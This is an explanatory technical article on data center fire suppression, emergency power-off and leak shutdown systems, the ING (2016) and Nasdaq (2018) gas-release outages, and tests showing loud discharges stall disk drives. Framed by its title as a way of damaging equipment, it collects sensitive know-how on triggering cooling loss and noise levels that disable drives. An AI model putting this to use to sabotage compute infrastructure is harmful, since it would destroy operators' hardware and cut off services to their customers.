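# Fire suppression and safety instrumented systems as means of damaging data center equipment

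## How data center fire suppression and safety shutdown systems work

Data centers house computer servers and, increasingly, AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Like refineries and chemical plants, they have protective systems that act without waiting for an operator. The most familiar one in a data center is fire suppression, which consists of smoke detectors, a controller, and a supply of gas or water. A refinery's safety instrumented system similarly closes valves or cuts power when pressure or temperature passes a limit. These systems flood rooms, stop fans and cut power, so they can cause damage if they act at the wrong time. If they fail to act when needed, the building is left exposed.

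Fires in data centers are rare. *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018), a paper from Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports a 2017 survey in which 11% of about 580 respondents had ever experienced one. The case for suppression rests on how much damage a fire could do. A 1959 fire in a US Air Force computer room at the Pentagon burned for more than five hours and did an estimated $7 million of damage, according to Fire Buyer's *Inert gas data centre fire protection and hard disk drive damage*, an undated trade article. The US National Fire Protection Association responded by drafting NFPA 75, its standard for protecting computer equipment, which it has revised ever since.

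### From smoke to discharge

A releasing panel controls the suppression system. It receives signals from smoke detectors and manual switches, and it discharges gas or admits water when the right combination arrives. It also drives interlocks, which are fixed links that force one system to act based on the state of another. For example, an interlock can stop the ventilation fans when the fire alarm is triggered.

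A template for contracts on US military buildings, NAVFAC's *Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2026), gives a typical order of events for a gas system:

1. One detector senses smoke. The panel sounds an alarm in the room so that people leave, closes the doors, and sets off the building's main fire alarm.
2. A second detector senses smoke. The panel sounds a distinct pre-discharge signal, shuts down the ventilation and air conditioning, closes the dampers (flaps in the air ducts) and starts a countdown of no more than 60 seconds. Some designs also cut power to the protected equipment at this point.
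3. During the countdown, a person can stop the release with an abort switch, which works only while someone holds it.
4. If the countdown runs out, the panel discharges the gas, and lights outside the room warn people not to enter. Designs that have not yet cut the power may do so now.
5. The gas stays in the room long enough to keep the fire from rekindling. Firefighters then start an exhaust system from outside to clear the air.

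The requirement for a second detector, called coincidence detection, is meant to keep one faulty or dirty detector from emptying the cylinders. FIA's *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from the British fire industry's trade association, explains that the countdown allows time for people to leave, dampers to close and pressure vents to open, and that staff may be able to avert an unwanted release. British practice sets a normal maximum of 30 seconds. The association thinks many sites apply that limit too rigidly, since the security doors of a large data center can delay a trained responder for longer than that, but it still regards a longer countdown as the exception.

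Many data centers also use air-sampling detectors, which draw air through pipes to a sensitive instrument that detects smoke very early. NAVFAC's alarm sequence for these detectors has several levels, and the lowest only alerts staff. This suits electronics, which tend to smolder for some time before they burn.

Shutting down the fans in step 2 is the part of the sequence least suited to modern data centers. In the 1980s, when air moved slowly through computer rooms, the first alarm usually stopped the air conditioning so that smoke could rise to a second detector on the ceiling, and the second alarm then released the gas and cut all power. Euralarm's *Guidance on Selection of Fire Protection Systems for Data Centers* (2025), from the European trade association for fire and security equipment, says that operators can no longer stop the airflow because modern equipment would rapidly overheat.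 However, moving air dilutes smoke and can keep it from reaching a detector. NAVFAC's template keeps the shutdown but instructs designers to review how the room cools its equipment before choosing a detection method. Where a hall follows the older sequence, two smoke detectors are enough to stop its cooling, even if no gas is released.

### Inert gas, chemical gas and water

Halon was the standard gas for computer rooms for several decades, but it damages the ozone layer, and new production stopped in 1994. Two families of gas replaced it. Both leave no residue and are known as clean agents.

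Inert gas suppression floods the room with nitrogen, argon or a mixture until there is too little oxygen for a fire to burn. Air is about 21% oxygen. Fire Buyer gives 16% as the minimum for combustion and 13–15% as the level after a discharge, while Uptime Institute gives a usual target of 12.5%. The system adds gas equal to about a third of the room's volume, so the room needs vents that open automatically to relieve pressure that can otherwise damage walls. Chemical gases, mostly halocarbons such as those sold as FM-200 and Novec 1230, work mainly by absorbing heat. Systems that use them need less gas, at much lower pressure.

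Pre-action sprinklers keep water out of the pipes above the equipment until an alarm is triggered. Water then leaves only the sprinkler heads that heat has opened, so a false alarm can fill the pipes without wetting anything if the heads are intact. A gas system has no such second barrier at the nozzle and always discharges into the whole room. The following comparison draws on Uptime Institute, Euralarm and Fire Buyer.

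| | Inert gas | Chemical gas | Pre-action sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Cylinders at 200–300 bar | Liquefied gas, mostly at 25–40 bar | Water supply behind a valve |
| Effect on a fire | Starves it of oxygen, including inside cabinets | Removes its heat, including inside cabinets | Controls it near the open heads; may not reach a fire inside a rack |
| Effect on equipment | No residue; the noise can disturb or damage disk drives | No residue; a large fire can break the gas down into other compounds | Wets it; power usually has to go off, and drying can take days |
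| Effect on people | Enough oxygen to leave safely at design levels; a cylinder with a broken valve can kill | Most types are not toxic at design levels | Little direct risk, but a danger of electric shock if power stays on |

Specialists disagree about whether data centers should use sprinklers or gas. Uptime Institute recommends pre-action or similar dry-pipe sprinklers for nearly all data centers and considers gas unnecessary outside rare cases such as supercomputing facilities. Euralarm, whose members sell this equipment, rates gas as most suitable for server rooms and sprinklers as poorly suited, because racks and the enclosures around them shield a fire from the droplets. Euralarm mainly considers how each system performs in a real fire and how soon the business can resume. Uptime Institute gives more weight to what happens when there is no fire, since its 2017 survey found that accidental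 discharges were three times as common as fires.

That ratio is old, and it covers discharges of every kind and severity. Uptime Institute's own incident database suggests a smaller problem. Of 54 incidents involving inert gas systems, 15 were accidental discharges, and two of those led to downtime. Many of the 54 took place in support areas with no servers to damage. Most facilities were still exposed to the risk, since in the same survey 54% relied on gas alone and another 28% had both gas and water.

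Uptime Institute also found no case in which a chemical gas release had damaged disk drives, although chemical systems were 3.5 times as common as inert ones across all industries. 3M, which made one of the chemical gases, promoted the same point, but the institute had also searched its own records and press reports. Chemical systems are probably safer for drives because they discharge at lower pressure and for a shorter time, and so make less noise.

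### Decibels and disk drives

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. Engineers measure its loudness as sound pressure level, in decibels (dB), and every additional 20 dB means ten times the sound pressure. Zero dB is roughly the faintest sound a person can hear. At 120 dB the pressure variation is a million times greater, but still only about one five-thousandth of normal atmospheric pressure. Uptime Institute cites 120 dB as a high measurement for a gas system operating with its alarm sounding. One operator told the institute that drive makers were asking for limits as low as 90 dB two meters from the disk. The 30 dB difference is a factor of about 32 in sound pressure.

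A hard disk drive stores data as magnetic marks on spinning platters, in concentric rings called tracks. A read/write head at the end of a pivoting arm floats just above the surface. The head continually reads position marks on the platter, and a small motor adjusts the arm to keep the head over its track. Fire Buyer describes drives with about 250,000 tracks per inch, which puts the tracks roughly 100 nanometers apart. The head must stay within 15% of that spacing, or about 15 nanometers. Newer drives have even more closely spaced tracks. If vibration pushes the head too far off its track, the drive stops reading and writing until the head settles. Loud noise can interrupt a drive this way or, in some cases, ruin it.

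### Safety instrumented systems and their counterparts in a compute hall

Industrial plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. In normal operation, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work. These are industrial computers that read sensors and adjust pumps, valves and motors. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this normal control. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, an SIS consists of sensors, a "logic solver" that compares their readings with preset limits, and final elements such as valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state. The logic solver is the safety controller, and some models contain three processors that check one another.

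*Integrated and Separate* (2017), by the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with the functional safety standards, gives the reasons for keeping control and safety systems separate. A fault in the control system should not also disable the protection against that fault. Engineers change control programs often and safety programs seldom, and separation lets them change the control programs without affecting the safety programs. It also makes the safety system easier to test and secure.

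Plants separate control and safety systems to different degrees. In the strictest arrangement, called an air gap, the two systems share no network, workstation or controller, and often come from different suppliers. A looser arrangement adds a simple data link between them. In an "integrated" system, the controllers remain separate but share a network and sometimes a workstation for programming both. In a "common" system, a single controller runs both kinds of logic. The association noted in 2017 that integrated systems were becoming more prevalent, that common systems were still few, and that cyber risk rises with each degree of integration.

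According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Most compute halls, the rooms that hold a data center's servers or accelerators, have no system of this kind. A building automation system may link their ventilation, electrical and fire equipment, but it is ordinarily used for comfort, energy saving and monitoring. Several separate devices provide the protection.

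The releasing panel is the closest counterpart to a safety instrumented system. It also has sensors, a controller and final elements, and it acts on the room without an operator's approval.

Emergency power-off is a cruder system, usually triggered by a large button near an exit or in an adjoining room. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, the US electrical code's article on computer rooms requires it to disconnect both the computer equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. Many halls could do without the button, because most US jurisdictions require it only where the owner wants the more flexible wiring that the same article permits, according to TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button*. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* reports that accidental presses were historically a major cause of outages, usually because someone mistook the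 button for a door release.

At least one person has pressed the button deliberately. In April 2007, Lonnie Denison, a contract employee with a grievance against his employer, broke the glass cover over the button at the California grid operator's data center in Folsom and pushed it. The operator could not communicate with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). Denison pleaded guilty that December.

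Liquid cooling, which many AI accelerators need, has added another cause of automatic shutdowns. Water-based coolants conduct electricity, so a leak can destroy a server. *Leak Detection and Intervention*, a paper by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues for the industry's Open Compute Project, describes detection at three levels. A small management processor responds to leaks inside a server, a rack manager responds to leaks in a rack, and the unit that pumps coolant to a row of racks reports leaks there to the building management system. Automatic responses include cutting power, closing valves and stopping the pumps. Equinix, a large data center operator, describes valves that close automatically after a leak in *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026). NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks also have leak fail-safes, and the company's administrator guide, *Leak Detection*, shows two servers down, each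 flagged with a "large" leak.

The last of these protections is built into the servers, so it can still work when the building's controls have failed. If coolant or air stops flowing, processors first slow down to produce less heat, then switch off if the temperature keeps rising.

### False activation and failure on demand

Any protective system can do harm by acting when there is no danger, called a false activation, or by failing to act when there is, called a failure on demand. A false activation that discharges gas or water is called a false release.

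IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, classes false activations as "safe failures" because they normally put the equipment into a safe state. The label suits a chemical reactor that is harmless once it stops, but it doesn't suit every industrial system. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that shutdowns and restarts stress equipment, and that some false activations are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag inflating while the car is moving. The label fits a compute hall badly because a false activation may expose equipment that was working normally to a loud discharge, a loss of cooling or an abrupt loss of power.

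Designers can reduce either kind of failure by adding sensors and choosing how many must agree before the system acts, which engineers call voting. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), from a process safety consultancy, works through an example with identical devices:

| Devices that must signal danger | Chance of failure on demand | False activations, relative to one device |
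|---|---|---|
| The only one | 3.3% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.14% | 2 |
| Both of two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Any two of three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

If either of two devices can trigger the system, it still protects the room when one fails silently, but a fault in either device can cause a false activation. Requiring both to agree prevents a single false signal from triggering the system, but one dead device then disables the protection. A third device eases this trade-off at additional cost. Coincidence detection in a computer room works similarly. It requires signals from any two of the room's detectors, so smoke has to reach two working detectors before the system releases the gas.

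The very small fractions in the table depend on the devices failing independently. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate of false activations when both of two devices must agree as

2(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

where λ is the rate of false signals from one device, T is the average repair time and β is the share of faults that strike both devices at once. Kenexis' figures fit this formula with β at zero. If β were 5%, the second term would dominate, and requiring agreement would cut false activations to about a twentieth of the single-device rate, not to 1/1,550. Smoke detectors in a hall share one obvious influence, the air. The FIA warns that a trivial component failure can set off several detectors in quick succession because the airflow spreads its smoke, and that a power unit may arc, go out by itself and still leave a cloud large enough to satisfy two of them. A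 second detector gives good protection against a faulty detector and much less against a real but harmless puff of smoke.

Setting each sensor's sensitivity involves the same compromise. Berktold and colleagues note that condensation on pipes can cause false leak alarms, which is a reason to make detection less sensitive. They also describe a US national laboratory where coolant seeped through cheap seals too slowly to trigger the leak detection. Staff noticed that the loop needed topping up too often, and the laboratory moved its sensing cable closer to the joints. Operators also differ in how they respond to alarms. Some have enough spare capacity to shut down servers at the first sign of a leak, while others want to avoid any shutdown and prefer that a person look first.

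False activations can also lead to failures on demand. Ye observes that frequent false trips make operators trust a safety function less, and that they may then bypass it temporarily or permanently. Data center operators can do the same by switching the releasing panel to "manual only", so that no combination of detectors can discharge the gas. The FIA says this approach is wrongly adopted, and that staff are likely to leave the panel in that mode when they go home, so the room has no fire suppression until somebody returns to operate it.

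## The gas releases at ING Bank in 2016 and Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges in 2018

Two accidents supply most of the public evidence that an inert gas release can cripple a working data center. In September 2016, ING Bank's Romanian business discharged gas in its main data center in Bucharest during a planned test of the fire suppression system. In April 2018, a false release occurred at the data center near Stockholm that ran Nasdaq's Nordic and Baltic exchanges. Neither building was on fire, and neither company described the event as sabotage.

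In both cases, the noise of the gas release appears to have disabled disk drives almost immediately, and customers then waited hours for failover, the switch to a backup site. The damage and the outage should be explained separately, because a company can lose a room full of servers and still serve its customers if failover works.

### ING Bank in Bucharest

ING scheduled its test for Saturday, 10 September 2016. The gas was Inergen, which Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes as a mix of nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide. The data center was handling live transactions at the time. At 13:00 the storage system began to produce errors, and cash machines, card payments and online banking stopped working. The bank's statement that evening, quoted in Romania Insider's *More than one million clients affected as ING Bank's system crashes*, described an "unforeseen technical situation"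 and did not mention the gas. On Sunday the bank attributed the failure to the gas, which it said had "severely and unexpectedly" affected several servers and the storage system, according to Romania Insider's *ING Bank pays back fees to clients affected by system crash*.

ING had issued about 1.2 million cards and processed over 200,000 card transactions, worth some €13.7 million, on an average day. Shops that relied entirely on its card terminals, including the supermarket chain Lidl, could take only cash. Posirca reported for the news site Business Review that customers complained on Facebook that they could not pay for fuel or settle restaurant bills. Online banking came back at 21:15, after a little over eight hours, and card payments at 23:00, after ten. The bank promised to refund customers' fees for withdrawing cash from other banks' machines.

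ING disclosed little about the hardware in its statements. Most public details come from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, which spoke to ING's spokeswoman in Romania and to unnamed people familiar with the system. It reported that the noise destroyed dozens of hard drives by shaking their read/write heads off the data tracks. One source said that the accident had compromised the main data center "for the most part", and ING faced several weeks of checking every piece of equipment. In the meantime, the bank ran entirely on its backup site within a couple of miles.

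Noise is the likely cause of the damage at ING, although the bank's statement blamed the gas and did not mention noise. The gas does not harm electronics chemically and cools the room only slightly. A year earlier, Siemens, which makes fire suppression systems, had published a white paper that attributed storage faults after inert gas discharges to noise "with a high degree of certainty".

The bank monitored the sound during the test. An anonymous source told Motherboard that it was as loud as the equipment could register, over 130 dB, so the true peak may have been higher. That is about three times the sound pressure of Uptime Institute's high measurement for a gas system. The figure should be treated with some caution because it rests on that one source and Motherboard doesn't give the distance between the meter and the drives. Silicon UK's *ING Bank Data Centre Taken Offline By Noisy Fire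 System* and DCD, a data center trade publication, both took the figure from Motherboard.

ING's spokeswoman told Motherboard that "the drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage". People familiar with the system told the same reporter that the pressure had been higher than expected. Both accounts could be true, since a drill can follow its plan and still release gas at an unexpectedly high pressure. Neither account included a pressure reading.

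Whether the pressure at ING was too high matters to other data centers. Excess pressure would mean a fault in one installation, which an inspection might have caught. But if the system performed as designed, then a correctly built inert gas system could destroy drives, and any room with similar nozzles and drives was at risk. Ed Ansett of the consultancy i3 Solutions Group saw the problem as one of ordinary design, and DCD quotes his advice to baffle the nozzles or place them away from the storage racks. The published accounts of the accident near Stockholm mention no excess pressure, which also favors the second explanation.

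### Nasdaq's exchanges near Stockholm

The American exchange company Nasdaq also runs exchanges in the Nordic and Baltic countries. The data center provider DigiPlex built a facility for it just outside Stockholm (MarketVoice, 2015). Nasdaq (2016) told its members that this facility, in Upplands Väsby, would become the primary site by June 2016, with an existing site called PORT as the backup. Nasdaq rented a module of the building and installed its own equipment there.

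According to The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives*, DigiPlex advertised that Väsby had very early smoke detection, a suppression system that used a mixture of nitrogen and argon, and nozzles with silencers. Kidde, which supplies that type of system, described it as "safe for personnel and equipment". The Register found nothing in Kidde's documentation about checking whether nozzle noise might harm disk drives.

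On the morning of Wednesday, 18 April 2018, the system discharged into Nasdaq's module. DigiPlex said there had been no fire, according to the business news site Quartz. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Reviews Nordic Shutdown as Regulators Question Backups* reports that Nasdaq blamed an "errant fire extinguisher system" and promised to look for the root cause. *Nasdaq operated stock exchanges in Europe halted by fire extinguisher sound* (Janita, 2018) attributes the release to a false fire alarm, based on a report in the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. Janita's article is weak evidence about what triggered the release, since it also claims that the system uses an explosion to consume the oxygen in the room. It is still unclear whether a detector, the releasing panel, a valve or a person set off the gas.

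The noise destroyed disk drives and crashed the servers that depended on them. Henrik Husman of Nasdaq told Helsingin Sanomat that a large number of servers no longer worked. The room held hundreds of servers, and there were not enough replacements in Sweden, so Nasdaq flew new ones in. The Register concluded that the silencers "didn't appear to work". That is a fair reading, although the advertisement for the building does not show which nozzles were installed in Nasdaq's module or how much noise their manufacturer expected them to remove.

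Quartz reported that the release affected no other DigiPlex customer. An article on TheBigRedGuide, a fire industry site, says the release also affected the systems of two Scandinavian banks, but it refers only to media reports and promotes a silencer made by the WAGNER Group. Quartz's version fits better with a discharge inside Nasdaq's own module.

Trading in shares and bonds stopped in Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Derivatives and commodities trading also stopped. Norway's main stock exchange did not belong to Nasdaq and stayed open, but Nasdaq Oslo, a separate exchange for commodity derivatives, went down. Sweden's National Debt Office postponed a bond auction to Thursday, and Nasdaq said it would cancel any trades from early in the day.

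Traders thought they had been lucky because European markets were calm. Ole Kjaer Jensen, head of equity trading at Denmark's Sydbank, told Bloomberg that the effect would have been dramatically bigger if markets had been falling steeply. A Finnish portfolio manager said busy days of company earnings reports were due the following week.

Share trading restarted shortly after 14:00 in Stockholm. Janita gives the time as 15:00, which is the same moment in Helsinki time. Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, reports in its inspection report *Tilsynsrapport* (2020) that Nasdaq Oslo was down from the opening until "13:15 CET". The commodities market may have reopened about an hour before the others, or the regulator may have meant Central European Time literally. Norway was on summer time that day, so 13:15 CET would have been 14:15 in Oslo and Stockholm, and the markets would have restarted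 at about the same time.

The Väsby site was out of service for much longer than the halt lasted. In a notice the same day, Nasdaq (2018) told members that it would run its markets from PORT on Thursday. Members could send share orders through either site, but they could reach the derivatives and commodities markets only through PORT. Some high-frequency traders, who place their computers close to the exchange's own to save fractions of a second, could not take part. Janita puts high-frequency trading at around a fifth of daily volume in Helsinki.

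Nasdaq had planned to move everything back to Väsby on Monday, 23 April. On the Friday before, Nasdaq (2018) announced that the main trading systems would stay at PORT until further notice, although members could already reach most services through Väsby again. The company also had to postpone a software upgrade planned for that Monday. Nasdaq's *no 24/18 Genium INET upgrade to version 5.0.0205* (2018) set a new date of 9 June.

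### How much of each outage came from weak failover

European rules expect a trading venue to resume within about two hours of a disruption, and Nasdaq Oslo had set itself the same limit. Share trading in Stockholm normally opens at 9:00, so Nasdaq's halt lasted about five hours. A failover that only just met the two-hour limit would have shortened it by about three hours.

An undated Nasdaq test schedule allows only half an hour, from 11:00 to 11:30, for moving share trading to the backup site, after which members check their own connections. By that measure, slow failover accounts for about four and a half of the five hours, but this is probably too high. Staff begin a rehearsal with both sites healthy, whereas on 18 April they had to work out what had failed, and Nasdaq told Bloomberg that it had to verify every system at the backup site before it opened the markets. However, if the release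 came well before 9:00, the switch took even longer than the halt. Three to four and a half hours seems a reasonable estimate of how much of the delay better failover could have prevented.

The best evidence on why the switch to the backup site was slow comes from Finanstilsynet, which inspected Nasdaq Oslo between the autumn of 2018 and the following winter. Nasdaq Oslo outsourced many of its IT systems to a sister company, Nasdaq Stockholm. Its internal auditor had warned before the accident that moving these systems to the backup site might well take more than two hours. Nasdaq Oslo knew of the warning but did not follow the auditor's recommendations. Finanstilsynet found little or no overlap between the risks the auditor had raised and those in the company's own risk review.

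The company's self-assessment improved little after the accident. In December 2018, before making its planned improvements, it rated its compliance with the two-hour rule as "Compliant with no changes". Finanstilsynet told the company that this could not be correct. The regulator also saw a conflict of interest because the chair of Nasdaq Oslo's board was also the chief executive of Nasdaq Stockholm, and so represented both the customer and the supplier.

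The difficulty lay partly with Nasdaq's members. Many had no automatic way to switch to the backup site, and switching by hand had probably taken more than two hours. An exchange could therefore restore its own systems on time and still have too few members connected to open. Finanstilsynet suggested that Nasdaq Oslo might reopen without members who had chosen not to install adequate systems. It added that trading can resume only if the orders in the market are representative, which limits how many members an exchange can exclude.

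Nasdaq Oslo's main channel to its members also failed when the trading system went down, and the alternatives were haphazard and lacked capacity. In 2016, ING lost its website, text messages and email along with its payment systems, and it apologized for not informing customers in the first hours. Both companies' channels for explaining an outage depended on the data center that was down. Finanstilsynet asked Nasdaq Oslo to have a channel independent enough to survive such a failure and to test it regularly.

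Finland's regulator also said that it would investigate why the backup had taken so long. It told Bloomberg that it might consider penalties if Nasdaq had prepared badly, but that it would have to take account of anything the company could not have anticipated. That allowance applies better to the damage than to the outage. Few exchanges in 2018 would have predicted that their fire suppression system would destroy their disk drives, but a backup site is meant to cover the loss of the main one, whatever the cause. Finanstilsynet took a similar view, observing that the consequences had much in common with those of a cyberattack and that better preparation for one would help against the other. It did not suggest that anyone had attacked Nasdaq.

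Nasdaq Oslo told the regulator that it had since reduced the risk considerably. Nasdaq has also moved its backup site and continues to run tests. Nasdaq's *IT* (2025) scheduled the move for April and May 2025, and Nasdaq's *IT* (2026) announced a test for Saturday, 3 October 2026, in which members could log in and look up data but not trade. Such a test shows whether members can connect to the backup site, but it is weaker evidence that a market could reopen quickly after losing its main site on a working day.

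ING's ten-hour outage is harder to break down by cause. Daniel Llano, the head of its retail banking business, said that switching to the backup site took longer than in the bank's regular tests because of the scale and complexity of the faults. Motherboard reported that the backup site needed a cold start, meaning staff had to start systems that were not already running. A backup that runs continuously alongside the main site can take over much sooner but costs more to maintain.

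The bank also made an extra copy of its database before it restored services, and it acknowledged that this prolonged the outage. Counting that time as weak failover would be unfair, because a storage failure in the middle of live transactions may leave some records incomplete, and reopening with wrong balances is worse for a bank than staying closed for another hour or two. ING gave no separate time for the copy, so an estimate like the one for Nasdaq is not possible. Still, with a working backup site within a couple of miles, most of the ten hours went on recovery, and only a faster recovery could have shortened the outage.

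Unlike Nasdaq, ING knew in advance when the gas would discharge, so it could have moved its services to the backup site first. Customers would then have noticed little, although the drives would still have been exposed to the discharge.

Better failover would not have prevented the damage to the hardware. Nasdaq would still have needed to fly in servers, and ING's main data center would still have been mostly out of use. Each company also relied heavily on its backup site for a time, and a second accident there during that period could have caused a much longer outage than the first.

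### Other reported releases

There is little evidence for other cases. The Register mentions in one sentence that a release in Sydney damaged disk drives around 2014, without identifying the operator or the losses. DCD reported in 2016 that a similar shockwave was believed to have knocked out a Glasgow City Council data center the year before, but it did not say who believed this or why. The Sydney case is plausible, while the Glasgow one is closer to a rumor. Press lists can also mix different kinds of failure, as when Gizmodo grouped the ING and Nasdaq accidents with a 2017 outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which servers lost their cooling.

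Damaging releases may well have been rare before the 2010s. In a paper quoted by Motherboard, IBM specialists Brian Rawson and Kent Green noted that early disk drives had much wider spacing between tracks, which they thought was a likely reason the problem had gone unnoticed until recently.

Underreporting is another likely reason the list is short. ING's outage affected more than a million cardholders and Nasdaq's affected markets in seven countries, so both companies had to explain what happened. An operator with few customers, or whose backup took over smoothly, could replace its drives without disclosing the incident. DCD had already urged operators to speak openly about failures that others could avoid.

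The public record also leaves out releases that did little harm, which make up most of the accidental discharges in Uptime Institute's database. The ING and Nasdaq releases became well known because the outages were severe, so they are good evidence that a release can destroy drives but don't reliably indicate how often this happens.

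## Measurements of disk drives exposed to loud sound

Several years before the accidents at ING and Nasdaq, engineers knew that noise could disturb disk drives. In 2008 Brendan Gregg, an Australian engineer at the computer company Sun, discovered that shouting at a running drive slowed it considerably, according to the University of Sydney's *The internal components of a hard disk* (2017). The first reports of drives failing during gas releases date from around 2007, according to Fire Buyer, or around 2009, according to the University of Sydney. Since then, manufacturers of fire suppression systems have tested drives in laboratories, and security researchers have studied what an attacker could do with sound.

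The tests consistently show that a gas release can be loud enough to slow or stop many drives while the noise lasts. The evidence on permanent damage is less consistent. Most of the drives in these experiments recovered, but ING reportedly lost dozens in a single release.

### From the nozzle to the data track

According to Fire Buyer, an inert gas system discharges at 60–69 bar. The gas expands to room pressure as it leaves the nozzle, and some of its energy becomes noise. The noise is usually loudest at the start, because the pressure falls as the cylinders empty.

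The sirens that warn people to leave are also loud. Standards require 90–120 dB, according to Siemens' *Leise Löschung* (2022), an updated German edition of the white paper the company published before the ING accident. Electronic sirens are typically near the bottom of that range, and pneumatic ones, which run on compressed gas, near the top.

Sound from the nozzle reaches a drive both directly and by reflecting off the walls. It vibrates the drive's case, and the vibration spreads to the spindle that turns the platters and to the arm that carries the heads. Siemens presents this path as a supposition and did not study in detail how storage cabinets change it. Fans and the moving arms of other drives also shake the drives in a cabinet, so they can tolerate less additional vibration when the gas discharges.

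Some pitches disturb a drive much more than others because its parts resonate. Each part has natural frequencies, at which small repeated pushes build into a large movement. Dutta tested this idea at Michigan Technological University in *Performance of Hard Disk Drives in High Noise Environments* (2017), with support from Tyco, a maker of fire suppression equipment that is now part of Johnson Controls. Dutta and a fellow student opened a 6-terabyte drive and tapped one of its platters with a hammer weighing less than five grams. They recorded the response with a microphone because a sensor attached to the platter would have changed how it vibrated.

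The platter had six strong resonances. In separate noise tests, a drive of the same model lost speed at nearly all the same pitches. But one resonance caused no appreciable loss, and the students could not make the arm vibrate over most of the range. Platter resonance is probably only part of the explanation, and the comparison covers a single model.

The limit of 15% of the track spacing applies to reading. *Blue Note*, a 2018 study of deliberate sound by Bolton, Rampazzi and colleagues, uses a stricter limit of 10%, or about 10 nanometers, for writing. The stricter limit makes sense because a head that strays while writing can spoil the data on the next track, whereas a drive can repeat a failed read. Both Dutta and Bolton's team found that noise disturbs writing more than reading.

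What happens next depends mainly on how far the head strays and for how long:

- **Slowed access.** The head leaves its track briefly and the drive has to try again. At 7,200 revolutions per minute, the same spot comes around about every 8 milliseconds, so repeated attempts soon add up. Speed returns when the noise fades.
- **A temporary stop.** The head is off its track so much of the time that the drive delivers no data. According to Siemens, the drive's error checks reject whatever the head reads, and after a long enough run of errors the drive switches itself off. It may then need a restart.
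- **Permanent damage.** In milder cases, the drive marks some areas of the disk as unusable and replaces them with spare ones. In the worst case, the head strikes the platter. The particles from this "head crash" cause further crashes, which can wear away the surface until the drive fails completely.

A storage system can fail even if none of its drives is physically damaged. Most data centers group their drives in a redundant array (RAID) so that the others can take over if one fails. Siemens notes that the array's controller can handle a single missing drive after a few seconds, but that it behaves unpredictably when many drives slow down or drop out together. Noise affects the whole room, so it is a common cause of failure, like the shared faults that weaken paired smoke detectors. This may explain how a minute or two of noise can lead to an outage of many hours.

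### Pressure, cold and chemistry as rival explanations

A gas release also raises the pressure in the room, cools the air and changes its composition. Each of these seemed a possible cause when the first reports appeared.

Siemens tested the effect of pressure by placing drives from four manufacturers in a pressure vessel and recording how fast they read data. A room with properly sized vents normally sees a rise of 1–3 millibars during a discharge, and the drives showed no particular sensitivity to that. The engineers then went up to 170 millibars, the limit of their equipment, at rates of up to 30 millibars per second, and still saw no effect. The result is convincing because 170 millibars is at least 50 times the normal rise. Fire Buyer adds that a drive has a filtered breather hole that equalizes the pressure inside and out, and that drive makers who examined failed units also ruled out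 air pressure.

The pressure at ING was reportedly higher than expected. Extra pressure in the room probably would not have harmed the drives, but extra pressure at the nozzles could have harmed them indirectly by making the discharge louder.

Cold is an even less likely cause. The room cools only slightly and warms up again within minutes, and a drive's metal case evens out the change. Siemens found condensation only on the pipes. Chemical damage is not a serious possibility because the gases are inert.

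The best evidence that noise causes the disturbances is that it has the same effect without any gas. Fire Buyer's article, which appears to be the 2012 paper by the IBM specialists Rawson and Green, reports that the sound of a discharge alone reproduced the performance loss seen in a real discharge. Siemens and Dutta also slowed and stopped drives using only loudspeakers. Noise is therefore enough to explain the disturbances, and there is no comparable evidence for the other three causes.

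### How loud is too loud

Both main test programs have commercial sponsors that benefit if customers believe ordinary nozzles endanger their data. Siemens sells a "silent" extinguishing system, and Johnson Controls promotes quieter nozzles. However, the two programs reached broadly similar results on different drives, and some of Siemens' findings do not help its sales.

Siemens ran its noise tests in 2009 on four drives of a type used for large archives. A loudspeaker one meter away produced noise of varying pitch and loudness while a computer measured how quickly each drive worked. The drives were not in a rack or a case, which Siemens considered the worst possible conditions. Serious effects usually began at about 120 dB, but below 110 dB for some drives and pitches. Spot checks on newer drives in 2014, 2020 and 2021 confirmed the earlier results.

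Siemens derived a rough scale from this work. Minor slowdowns can be expected above about 95 dB, and performance is likely to collapse above 120 dB. Above 140 dB, a level found in the direct jet from a standard nozzle, noise could destroy any delicate mechanism.

Dutta considered four drives too few to represent the market and tested 14. They ranged from 120 gigabytes to 10 terabytes and included two laptop drives, nine larger drives filled with air and three filled with helium. Each drive lay in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb sound, with loudspeakers above it. A computer wrote and read about a gigabyte of data nine times in blocks of random size. It then raised the noise in steps of 5 dB, from 80 dB to 130 dB, and repeated the process at each of 14 or more pitches.

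The computer moved on to the next pitch when a drive had lost half its speed. Dutta chose this limit because performance fell steeply beyond it and stopping there helped protect the drives. The study therefore provides much better evidence about when drives slow down than about what destroys them.

On average, drives lost half their speed at between 109 and 120 dB, depending on the pitch, which fits Siemens' findings well. The most sensitive were laptop drives, which could lose half their speed at 85 dB, and air-filled data center drives, which could do so at 90 dB. The helium drives withstood 120 dB at the lower pitches tested but were more vulnerable at higher ones. Two drives of the same model gave results within 5 dB of each other, so the differences between models seem to be real. However, 14 drives are a small sample, and the helium drives were also the largest, so other features of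 their design might explain their better results.

These thresholds explain why some drive makers have asked for sound limits as low as 90 dB. A limit that suits the average drive would not protect the most sensitive models.

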